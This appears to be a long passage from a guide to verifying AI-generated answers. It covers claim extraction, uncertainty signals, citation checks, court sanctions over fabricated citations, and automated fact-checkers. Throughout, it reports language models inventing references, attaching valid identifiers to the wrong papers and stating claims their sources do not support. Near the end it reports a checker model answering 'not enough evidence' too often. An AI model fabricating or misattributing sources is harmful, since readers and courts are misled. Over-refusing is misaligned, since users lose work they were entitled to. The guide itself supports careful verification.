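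On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and VeriScore both covered, the two methods separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck did better, at 57.1% against 51.8%, when the task also required separating false sentences from those the evidence did not settle. That distinction is useful to a reviewer, who would correct a false sentence but look for more evidence on an unsettled one.

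A person listing claims by hand can reasonably split an answer wherever one part could be false while the rest stays true, keeping every "only", "unless" and "if" with the part it limits. When a decision depends on a "because" or a "therefore", that link is worth listing as a separate claim.

### Claims without a citation

Writers do not repeat a citation after every sentence, so a missing citation may mean that the source is a paragraph away or that there is none. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a test of long research reports written by AI systems, sort claims into six types to tell these cases apart:

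| Type | Where the support is | Does DEER check it against a source? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | Yes |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | Yes |
| C | A citation in an earlier section or paragraph | Yes |
| D | None needed, because the sentence summarizes or introduces other parts | No |
| E | None needed, because it is general knowledge or the writer's own result | No |
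| F | The claim needs a source, but the report gives none | No |

For each type B or C claim, a language model finds the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citation, a step Han and colleagues call back-tracking. Only 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had their own citation, and back-tracking raised the share that DEER could check to about 91%.

In a test on 131 claims of types B and C, back-tracking found about 74% of the right citations, and about 71% of those it picked were right. Collecting every citation from a window of 15 sentences found 93% of the right citations, but only 56% of those collected were relevant. The wider search makes more sense for a severe claim, because missing a source can leave the claim unchecked, while an irrelevant source adds some reading time for the reviewer.

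DEER's treatment of type F claims suits a benchmark better than a safety check. These claims lower a report's evidence score, but DEER does not check whether they are true. In the apixaban answer, the dose would probably be type B, since it follows from the sentence that cites the guideline. The clearance of 35 mL/min would probably be type E or F, so nobody would recalculate it. A reviewer should instead check severe type F claims first.

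The sorting is also unreliable. The version that Han and colleagues adopted had an F1 score of 67.5 out of 100 for choosing among the six types, and 79 for only separating types A to C from the rest. A person should therefore review the claims that a program has excluded, at least for answers at levels 3 and 4.

### How well programs extract claims

If extraction misses a claim, that claim is never checked. Two members of Bouchard's team tested extraction by reading 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had taken from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were accurate but impossible to understand without the surrounding text. The model had also missed three claims.

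The 15 answers were about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Such text is mostly a series of facts about one subject, with few conditions that splitting could drop. A building code or treatment protocol has exceptions, thresholds and definitions that may be pages apart, so a result on biographies and encyclopedia topics may not apply to it.

Extractors seem to miss more claims in technical text. In two research reports where experts had marked the claims, the setup that Han and colleagues adopted missed about 9%, and a more expensive model missed about 4% at best. In *Peerify* (2026), which tested extraction from scientific peer reviews, Google's Gemma found 76.2% of the claims on a reference list. Another model wrote that list, so the true figure could be higher or lower. *NSF-SciFy* (2025), which extracted claims from summaries of US science grants, found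 that wrong claims were rare but missed claims were more common.

Wang and colleagues ran the same methods on several kinds of text, which allows a more direct comparison. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, VeriScore produced a verdict on 91.5% of the checkable sentences in biographies but only 69.2% and 67.0% in two sets of scientific answers. ElementCheck's share fell from 91.7% to 78.1% and 79.8%. Some of the loss may come from claims reworded too heavily for the scoring program to match them to a sentence.

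The choice of model also affected coverage, but not predictably. ElementCheck lost no coverage on the scientific answers when it ran on Qwen3-235B. VeriScore covered only 25.3% of the sentences about catalysis when it ran on GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o mini.

Errors other than omissions are harder to compare across studies. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) looked at 50 sets of claims that small models had extracted from biomedical answers. Twelve sets split a fact into redundant pieces, eight ran several facts together, and three contained a claim that was not in the answer. That last error affected about the same share of answers as in Bouchard's study, where one of the 410 claims extracted from 15 answers was unfaithful.

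*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports that of 500 claims from financial memos, 96% began and ended in the right place and 91% had the right type. The paper still has placeholders for another audit's results, so these figures deserve some caution.

*Peerify* points out that a missed claim only reduces how much of the text the checker covers, while a badly worded claim can lead to a wrong verdict. An organization can measure both problems on its own documents by having an expert mark the claims in a few typical answers and compare them with the program's list, paying particular attention to conditions and exceptions.

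### Signals that a model is unsure

The answers in Bouchard's study contained about 25 claims each. A reviewer who can't check them all has to choose which to check first. Severity is the first criterion, but many claims have similar severity, and signals that the model was unsure can help rank those. Four such signals are commonly used.

The first is agreement across repeated samples. The user asks the same question several times in separate conversations, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and sees how many of the new answers contain the claim. A program can do this with a small model that estimates the probability that one text implies another. If *m* is the number of new answers and *e*ⱼ is the probability that answer *j* implies the claim, then:

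agreement = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₘ) / *m*

If the probabilities for five new answers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the agreement is the average, 0.56. A correct detail can also score low if the other answers leave it out.

Semantic entropy measures how widely answers to one question differ in meaning. In the version for long answers, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, a model turns each claim into a question and answers it several times. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then:

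*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a model answers "What dose of apixaban should this patient take?" ten times. Regardless of wording, seven answers mean 5 mg twice daily and three mean 2.5 mg twice daily. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61, on a scale from 0 if all ten answers agree to 2.30 if all ten differ.

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every possible choice. A common confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens it chose, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). For four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.68. This average partly hides the low probability of the last token, which could be a drug dose. A low probability can also mean only that there were several good ways to word the sentence. Some services do not reveal token probabilities.

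Stated confidence is the simplest signal to get, since the user just asks the model how sure it is of each claim.

### How well the signals rank claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each claim against Wikipedia.

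The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The ranges cover the five models.

| AUROC for single claims | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
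| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.63 | 0.54–0.57 |

Agreement across samples was clearly the best of these signals. More elaborate methods, which map how the claims from all the samples relate to one another, scored at most 0.01 higher. Even so, on science and geography, a wrong claim outranked a correct one in about three of every ten pairs.

Semantic entropy may work better than it did here. Bouchard and colleagues found that many small claims turn into poor questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian and writer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and got better results.

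The study tested token probabilities only on whole answers, by measuring how well the score correlated with the share of correct claims in each biography. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. Agreement across samples, averaged over the claims in an answer, had correlations between 0.56 and 0.73 for the same four models.

Agreement also takes fairly little compute. Using more than five samples barely improved the results, so an answer with 25 claims needs about six extra runs of the model, including one to extract the claims. Semantic entropy, as tested in the study, needs about 175, because the model must write a question for every claim and then answer it six times.

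Reviewers can find most of the errors by first checking the claims with the lowest agreement. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the lowest agreement, accuracy rose from 72% for all the claims to about 90% for those that remained. Of every 100 claims, 28 were wrong, with about 23 of the errors in the low-agreement half and about five in the other.

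Technical work would probably benefit less, because the signals were weaker on science than on biographies. The science questions also covered only the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles, and Bouchard and colleagues warn that the methods may perform differently on obscure subjects, where errors are more likely.

Disagreement between checkers can also help rank claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted. Of the 11 that a second automated judge disputed, 3 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the 89 chosen at random (2.2%). With so few errors, the exact ratio is uncertain. All five errors were small changes to real guidance, such as a shifted threshold or a recommendation made stronger than in the guideline. Even without a second judge, a reviewer can give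 extra attention to claims that state thresholds or the strength of a recommendation.

### Errors that the model repeats

If the model wrongly recommends 5 mg twice daily in all ten samples, agreement is still close to 1 and semantic entropy is still 0. The token probabilities and stated confidence may well be high too.

All four signals measure how strongly the model favors an answer, so they can expose guesses but not mistakes it makes every time. A model can learn such a mistake from a common misconception, an outdated guideline or a rule that applies in another country. The false cut-off at 30 mL/min resembles a real European rule, so a model could plausibly repeat it in every sample. Such mistakes may account for many of the roughly 10% of claims that were still wrong in the high-agreement half of the biographies.

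Asking a different model is not a reliable solution, because models can share mistakes, as they did in Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit.

Severity should outweigh confidence even when the confidence score is fairly accurate. A claim with a 2% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of 50,000 dollars has an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. A claim with a 40% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of 500 dollars has an expected loss of 200 dollars. The first claim should be checked sooner, although it is 20 times less likely to be wrong. In practice, an uncertainty score does not directly give a probability such as that 2%. Bouchard and colleagues found the scores useful for ranking claims but poor as probabilities, although statistical methods can use claims with known answers to set thresholds on the scores.

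At levels 3 and 4, the reviewer therefore uses uncertainty only to choose the order of checks or to decide where a second opinion would help, never to skip a claim. At levels 1 and 2, the reviewer can also use it to decide which claims to leave unchecked.

For the apixaban answer, it is sensible to start by checking the dosing rule in claim 3 against the drug label, because the recommended dose depends on it. The label can then be used to check the dose and the missing warning about itraconazole. Checking the clearance takes a minute with a calculator. Claim 1 can wait until last, even if the model seemed least confident in it.

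## Checking that citations exist and say what is claimed

Claim 3 of the apixaban answer cites a real guideline that does not contain the rule, so a checker has to read the dosing table to find the error. Reading a source takes longer than looking up its title, which takes seconds.

### Six steps for each citation

1. Resolve the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's page. Medical articles usually also have a PMID, their number in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. A court decision has a volume and page number in a series of law reports, and a technical standard has a number and a year. If the answer gives no identifier, search for the exact title.
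2. Match the author, year and title with the record that comes up. If the record belongs to a different work, the reference fails, even though the identifier is real.
3. Open the full text. Abstracts and search results often leave out exceptions, and another model's summary can contain errors of its own.
4. Find the passage. Search for the number, drug or legal term in the claim, and compare any quotation word for word. If the passage credits another source, go to that source.
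5. Compare the passage with the claim. The two should agree on the population, the quantity, the conditions and the strength of the claim.
6. Check that the source is still valid. Look for a retraction, a correction, an amendment, a later decision that overrules it, or a newer edition.

The apixaban claim passes the first three steps and fails the fourth.

The fifth step takes the most judgment, since a claim can use the source's own words and still go beyond it. These examples are invented:

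| What to compare | The source | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A trial of a drug in adults aged 40 to 65 | The drug works in people over 80. |
| Quantity | Strokes fell from 2% of patients to 1% | Strokes fell by 50 percentage points. |
| Conditions | A bracket holds 500 kg when all four bolts are in place | The bracket holds 500 kg. |
| Strength | People who drank coffee had fewer strokes | Coffee prevents strokes. |

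When the cited source is a court decision, the checker also has to identify whose view the passage states. Judges often set out a party's argument before rejecting it, and a dissenting opinion is not the court's ruling.

For the sixth step, the publisher's current page is better than a saved copy, because a PDF downloaded before a retraction will not mention it. Lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case and flags those that overturned or weakened it. Commercial citators require a paid subscription. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the Free Law Project, a US nonprofit that publishes court records, is building a free one. For a technical standard, the newest edition is not always the right one, because a contract or building code may require an older edition.

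A written record lets someone else repeat the check. When the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit suspected false citations in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, it ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every authority they had cited and highlight the material they had quoted. A checker can keep a similar file, marking the relevant passage in each source and recording a verdict beside each claim.

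A claim can be correct even if its citation fails. In the orthodontic audit, Allaf and Ozcan examined 53 answers that a program had flagged for giving figures with few or no verified citations. They judged that 9 contained a wrong figure and 36 contained acceptable figures without a source, and they could not settle the other 8. When a citation fails, the checker should therefore look for a better source, and correct or delete the claim if there is none.

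### What "not found" can mean

Allaf and Ozcan used a program for the first steps. It looked up each DOI in CrossRef, a registry that holds details of publications from many publishers, and each PMID in PubMed. For a reference with only an author and date, it searched PubMed for the first author's surname, the year and the first six words of the title. If that found nothing, it searched for the title words alone. Each citation then had one of three outcomes:

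- *Verified* means that the search retrieved a record.
- *Not retrievable* means that every applicable search ran and found no record.
- *Not assessed* means that the request to the database failed, so the search never finished.

Earlier studies have commonly counted every citation without a verified record as a hallucination. By that rule, 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination of some kind. When Allaf and Ozcan counted only the citations that were not retrievable, along with the other kinds of hallucination, the number fell to 371 (74.2%). The other 78 answers had been counted only because a database request failed during checking, which added 15.6 percentage points to the models' measured error rate.

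The lower figure could be too low, since some of the unassessed citations may also have been invented. Between 24% and 43% of each model's citations were in this group:

| % of citations | Verified | Not retrievable | Not assessed | Not retrievable, as % of completed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.4 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 23.3 | 43.2 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 23.1 | 33.1 | 35 |
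| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.2 | 48.9 | 28.9 | 69 |

The last column excludes failed requests. Gemini and DeepSeek look equally good in the second column only because more of Gemini's requests failed. Repeating the failed requests would compare the models more reliably than either way of counting.

Even a completed search can miss a real source. Allaf and Ozcan warn that the two databases do not reliably cover preprints (papers released before peer review), books, clinical guidelines, journals outside the indexes, or articles published online ahead of print. They are also the wrong place to look for statutes or drug labels. If the apixaban answer had cited the FDA label, the best US source for the dose, this protocol would probably have classified the citation as not retrievable.

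A checker who finds nothing in one database should therefore try others. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025) searched for each title in PubMed and then in Google Scholar, which covers many more kinds of document. The issuing body's website is usually a better place to look for a guideline, standard or government report, and a library catalog is usually better for a book.

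A DOI that can't be found is stronger evidence of an invented citation than a title that can't be found, because a DOI works only if somebody has registered it. Allaf and Ozcan used a separate method to look up all 143 DOIs in the 69 answers that had citations but no verified ones, and found that none of the DOIs existed.

A search hit can also mislead, so the checker has to open whatever the search finds. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious, a brief cited a nonexistent decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, using a volume and page number that belonged to a different case. Searching for *Varghese* now brings up real decisions that discuss the fake one. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) discusses the problem legal databases have faced in deciding how to display such authorities.

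### Real identifiers that lead to the wrong paper

Invented references were once the main problem in medical text. Allaf and Ozcan cite a 2023 analysis in which ChatGPT fabricated 47% of its references and made mistakes in another 46%, leaving 7% both real and accurate.

Models with web search make different mistakes from models without it. In 2026, Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 review articles about cardiology with search switched on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were pure fabrications, or fewer than 2 in every 1,000 references overall. In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed identifier (PMID) was valid but belonged to a different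 article.

Someone who only clicked the links would have accepted all of that 77%, because every link opened a real paper. The second step of the procedure catches these errors and requires no medical knowledge, because the linked paper's title does not match the title in the reference list. As Allaf and Ozcan describe the orthodontic protocol, a DOI or PMID counted as verified if it retrieved a record, so a real number attached to the wrong paper could have passed.

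A mismatched PMID is a reference failure, and the intended paper may exist and support the claim, but Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made". The study is weak evidence for the article's other conclusion, that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones. The article bases this on a difference that was not statistically significant, but the P value was 0.052, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

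Shin and colleagues also tried an automated check on 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones, including every mismatched PMID and every fabrication, and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones (a specificity of 98.6%). A program can therefore do most of the checking of reference details, at least in a field as well indexed as cardiology.

### Whether the source supports the statement

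*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits a medical answer into statements and downloads the pages that the answer cites. A language model then judges whether any of those pages supports each statement. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

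Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These statements were clustered in certain answers, since an even spread would have affected far more answers. A checker who finds one therefore has reason to check the rest of that answer more closely.

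The models in that study are old, but newer ones showed the same pattern in HalluHard, where most failed research claims from models with search had correct references.

Legal research has the same gap. The Free Law Project's CourtListener has a free tool that finds the case behind a citation, and software developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. Hicks says the tool does not test whether a case supports the point, which takes "a careful read". Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a misused case can also pass a citator search and survive a quick skim if it concerns a related area of law.

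### Court filings

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin of the French business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. With a few exceptions, it leaves out mere allegations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave a total of 2,334 as of November 23, 2026. Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

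Charlotin has logged fewer new cases as 2026 has gone on, with 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline and that, all things considered, he does not think there are many cases. But the database can include only what judges notice and write about. If models now misdescribe real cases more often than they invent cases, the count could fall faster than the number of false statements.

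In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, had not verified it and had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it. The opinion by Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 fabricated quotations, 15 attributed to real decisions and one to the other side's brief. It also lists five other misstatements. For example, the brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the court had upheld it. Catching that mistake would have required reading the outcome of *Lewis*, not just confirming that the case exists.

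A Delaware case shows how a lawyer can correct a citation without checking it. In January 2026, opponents pointed out invented citations and quotations in a brief that a lawyer had revised with an AI tool, and he filed a corrected version the next day. Will (2026), in *Leiske v. Kidd*, found that the new version had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who run a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake in its success. The lawyer had defended the brief by insisting that his authorities were real. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

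The lawyer also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

Other penalties have been heavier. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI was the cause. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it came from. Law360's *Atty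 With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York went further and ended a case over false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them.

Statements about the evidence in a case need the same check as statements about the law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A checker can catch invented testimony by opening the trial transcript at the cited page.

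### Conference papers and a consultancy report

Expert review does not reliably catch invented references. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Those papers were about 1% of the accepted papers it had scanned. Reviewers who knew the field had approved each one, but reviewers mainly judge the method and results, and few have time to look up every entry in a long reference list.

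The Australian government commissioned a report on the country's welfare compliance system from Deloitte's Australian firm for about 440,000 Australian dollars. A university researcher noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. The firm said the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

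The researcher objected that several new references had replaced single invented ones, which suggested that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. Searching for a reference after writing a sentence invites this problem, because the writer is looking for agreement. A safer way to repair a failed citation is to read the best available source and then rewrite the claim to match it.

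### Sources that are hard to open or read

A paywalled article may be legally available for free elsewhere. Authors often deposit a version in a university repository, and PubMed Central holds the full text of millions of medical papers. Libraries can borrow or copy many others, and some authors will send their paper on request. An abstract can show that a claim is wrong, for example if it gives a different number of patients, but it is rarely enough to confirm a claim about dosage, exceptions or side effects. If a free copy is an early draft, the checker should look for changes in the published version.

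Technical standards are harder to find for free, though some publishers offer read-only access to standards that a law requires. An engineering firm may already hold a license, and buying one standard often costs less than an hour of an engineer's time. A blog or product brochure that quotes the standard can help locate the clause, but the quotation may come from an old edition or leave out a footnote.

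Old standards often survive only as scanned images. A text search finds nothing in them unless someone has run text recognition on the file, so an empty result does not mean that the value is missing. Text recognition can drop a decimal point or turn a 3 into an 8. The checker can use it to find the page but should read the value from the image, together with the table's column heading, units and footnotes.

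If the source is in another language, an official version may exist in a language the checker reads. For example, the European Medicines Agency publishes apixaban's European product text in English as well as Dutch. If not, the checker can use machine translation to find the passage and then compare the numbers with the original, remembering that "1,500" means one and a half in German. Words such as "not", "unless" and "at least" need extra care because a mistranslation can reverse the rule. At levels 3 and 4, someone who knows both the language and the subject should read the original passage.

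If the checker still cannot read the source, the verdict is "not assessed", as it is for a failed database request. Recording "supported" would be a guess, and "fabricated" would count an access problem as a model error. For a minor claim, a note that it is unverified may be enough. A claim at level 3 or 4 needs another primary source before anyone acts on it.

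## Automated checkers and how often they err

Programs can check most reference details, but deciding whether a claim is true also requires finding the right passage and interpreting it correctly. An organization with thousands of claims will want to automate some of that reading, and most automated checkers rely on a language model. On a test built from long research reports, the best checker gave a wrong verdict on about 13% of claims and the worst on almost half.

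### Checkers that search for evidence

Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024, together with LongFact, one of the question sets OpenAI has used to measure hallucination rates. In SAFE, a language model splits an answer into small claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a Google query, receives snippets (the few lines of text under each search result), and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the snippets support the claim.

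The passage that settles a technical claim is often in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long document, where no snippet shows it, so SAFE may reject a true claim. It may also accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to match. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, could contribute to a certain rare decay, and cited a review article. SAFE found only snippets that described the review in general terms and rejected the claim, which was true. A checker that opened the article found the supporting passage.

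That other checker was HalluHard's own judge, which reads full documents. A model plans a search and receives five candidate sources. It typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, then stops or searches again, up to five times. The program cuts the documents into blocks and keeps the most relevant, about 1,500 words in total. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reads those blocks and gives one verdict on the reference and another on the content. If it can't reach a verdict, a model that can search the web freely takes over.

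Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe a checker for the long reports that AI research agents write after reading many sources. A sentence in such a report may combine findings from several papers and cite none of them. Their program, DeepFact-Eval, has five steps:

1. Read the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. Write up to five search queries that cover different parts of the relevant literature.
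3. Retrieve documents through Google and have a cheaper model summarize each one.
4. Write follow-up questions for each document, to recover details that the summary left out.
5. Search once more if the evidence is still insufficient. Otherwise, give a verdict with reasons drawn from the documents.

HalluHard's judge tests whether the cited source supports a claim, while DeepFact-Eval tests whether the wider literature does. This means DeepFact-Eval can check claims that have no citation, and can reject a claim that its cited source supports if that source is outdated or disputed.

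### Agreement with human readers

Fan and colleagues compared three automated checkers with two students who had judged about 120 research claims by hand. One of the checkers was an OpenAI model with web search.

| Agreement on research claims | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
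| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three programs did about as well as a person on references. On content, HalluHard's judge came closest to the students, but its lead over SAFE is only six or seven claims in this small set. The programs' scores are also not strictly comparable with the students' score, because they measure agreement with the students' shared verdict, while the students' score measures agreement with each other. HalluHard's judge took about as long to run as the OpenAI model and cost about a third as much.

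SAFE had too little of the source text in about half of the content verdicts that it got wrong and HalluHard's judge got right. In the rest, the two programs differed in how strictly they interpreted the claim, which was also the main reason the students disagreed with each other. HalluHard's judge was sometimes too strict. It rejected one reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a summary of a book on learning because it included sample questions for teachers that fitted the book's advice but were not in the book.

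For law, Fan and colleagues asked one person to review 100 of the judge's verdicts. The reviewer agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. These figures may be slightly high because the reviewer was confirming or rejecting an existing verdict. In one error, the judge wrongly passed a model's statement that attributed a general rule about puns and double meanings in trademarks to a court decision on the name "Fish-Fri". The decision dealt with that phonetic spelling and did not set out the broader rule.

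If roughly one content verdict in eight is wrong, the failure rates in HalluHard could be several percentage points too high or too low, depending on whether false alarms or false passes are more common. Comparisons between models on the same questions should be more reliable if the judge makes similar mistakes on each model's answers.

### Opposite errors on research reports

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of checkers on DeepFact-Bench, which has 621 test claims from 15 research reports on subjects such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. They planted errors in 120 of the claims. A claim counts as wrong if reliable sources contradict it or the evidence does not settle it.

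DeepFact-Eval passes an estimated 23% of the wrong claims in its test. This estimate comes from the published results, which give each checker's accuracy, the share of supported claims it passes, and the share of passed claims that are supported. Together, these figures imply that about 61% of the test claims are supported, so 1,000 such claims would include 613 supported and 387 wrong ones. DeepFact-Eval passes 88.2% of the supported claims, or 541. Since 85.7% of the claims it passes are supported, it passes 631 in total, including 90 wrong ones.

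The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other checkers. VeriScore also judges claims from search snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. All the checkers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 except in the last row.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Wrong claims passed (estimate) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
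| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 23% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 20% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | 12% | 38% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 12% | 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 20% | Not reported |

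A program that passed every claim would be about 61% accurate, which is better than SAFE or VeriScore. Both reject most supported claims because they tend to treat a failed search as a lack of support. In a research report, the evidence for a sentence is often spread across a document, so no single snippet confirms it. SAFE catches about 80% of the wrong claims, but more than half of the claims it flags are correct.

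GPT-Researcher has the opposite problem. It finds documents on the right topic but accepts the claim without checking whether the details match. More searching did not help. A version with a larger budget cost $0.28 per claim and scored 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval did better, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its use of detailed questions to examine each document.

Checking several claims together saves money because related claims can share the same documents. A report with 300 claims would cost about $350 to check one claim at a time and $63 in groups of ten. Accuracy falls by seven percentage points, and Huang and colleagues call the loss of quality minor, but the share of wrong claims that pass nearly doubles, from 23% to 44%. Grouping is therefore reasonable for screening low-risk text but poorly suited to clearing a drug dose.

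DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage in this test because its output could influence the labels it was scored against. Specialists labeled the claims, then revised their labels over several rounds, and in two of those rounds they saw DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons. They could reject its arguments, and the planted errors did not depend on its verdicts, but it might score lower on labels it had not influenced.

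Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised accuracy by about four points, and the models of late 2026 would probably raise it further. No study in this section tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra as a checker.

### Checkers that compare a claim with a supplied source

If the user already has the source, such as the transcript behind a clinical note or the contract behind a summary, a checker only has to determine whether that source supports the claim, without searching for evidence.

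*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 general language models and MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, on examples from 14 public test sets. OpenAI's o1 had the best macro-F1 score, 88.7 out of 100, with nine worked examples in its prompt. Adding worked examples improved almost every model, so an organization can expect some gain from adding a few of its own correctly judged claims to the prompt.

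The scores depended heavily on the kind of document. Given worked examples, o1 scored 93.2 on scientific claims paired with abstracts, but 75.1 on a set with complex formats such as financial tables. MiniCheck scored 89.8 and 59.3 on the same two sets. Many of the most important values in engineering standards and drug labels are also in tables, so results on plain paragraphs may overstate how well checkers work on these documents. Seo and colleagues raised a small, 8-billion-parameter model's score on the complex formats from 58.5 to 66.0 by training it on 25,200 artificial examples that required several steps of reasoning.

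Many checkers can also answer that there is not enough evidence, and some do so too often. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small open models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims in November 2026. Each claim came with the five most relevant sentences from its source. The table counts a claim as a false pass if the model answered "support" when the source contradicted the claim or did not settle it.

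| Model | Accuracy | False passes | Supported claims not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 8% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 20% | 18% |

Qwen3 and Llama have the same accuracy, but Llama passes more than twice as many wrong claims. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims (33.7%). In some of these cases, the five sentences may not have included the right one. But on a separate set of scientific claims, the search found at least one relevant sentence 94% of the time, so excessive caution probably explains much of the rest.

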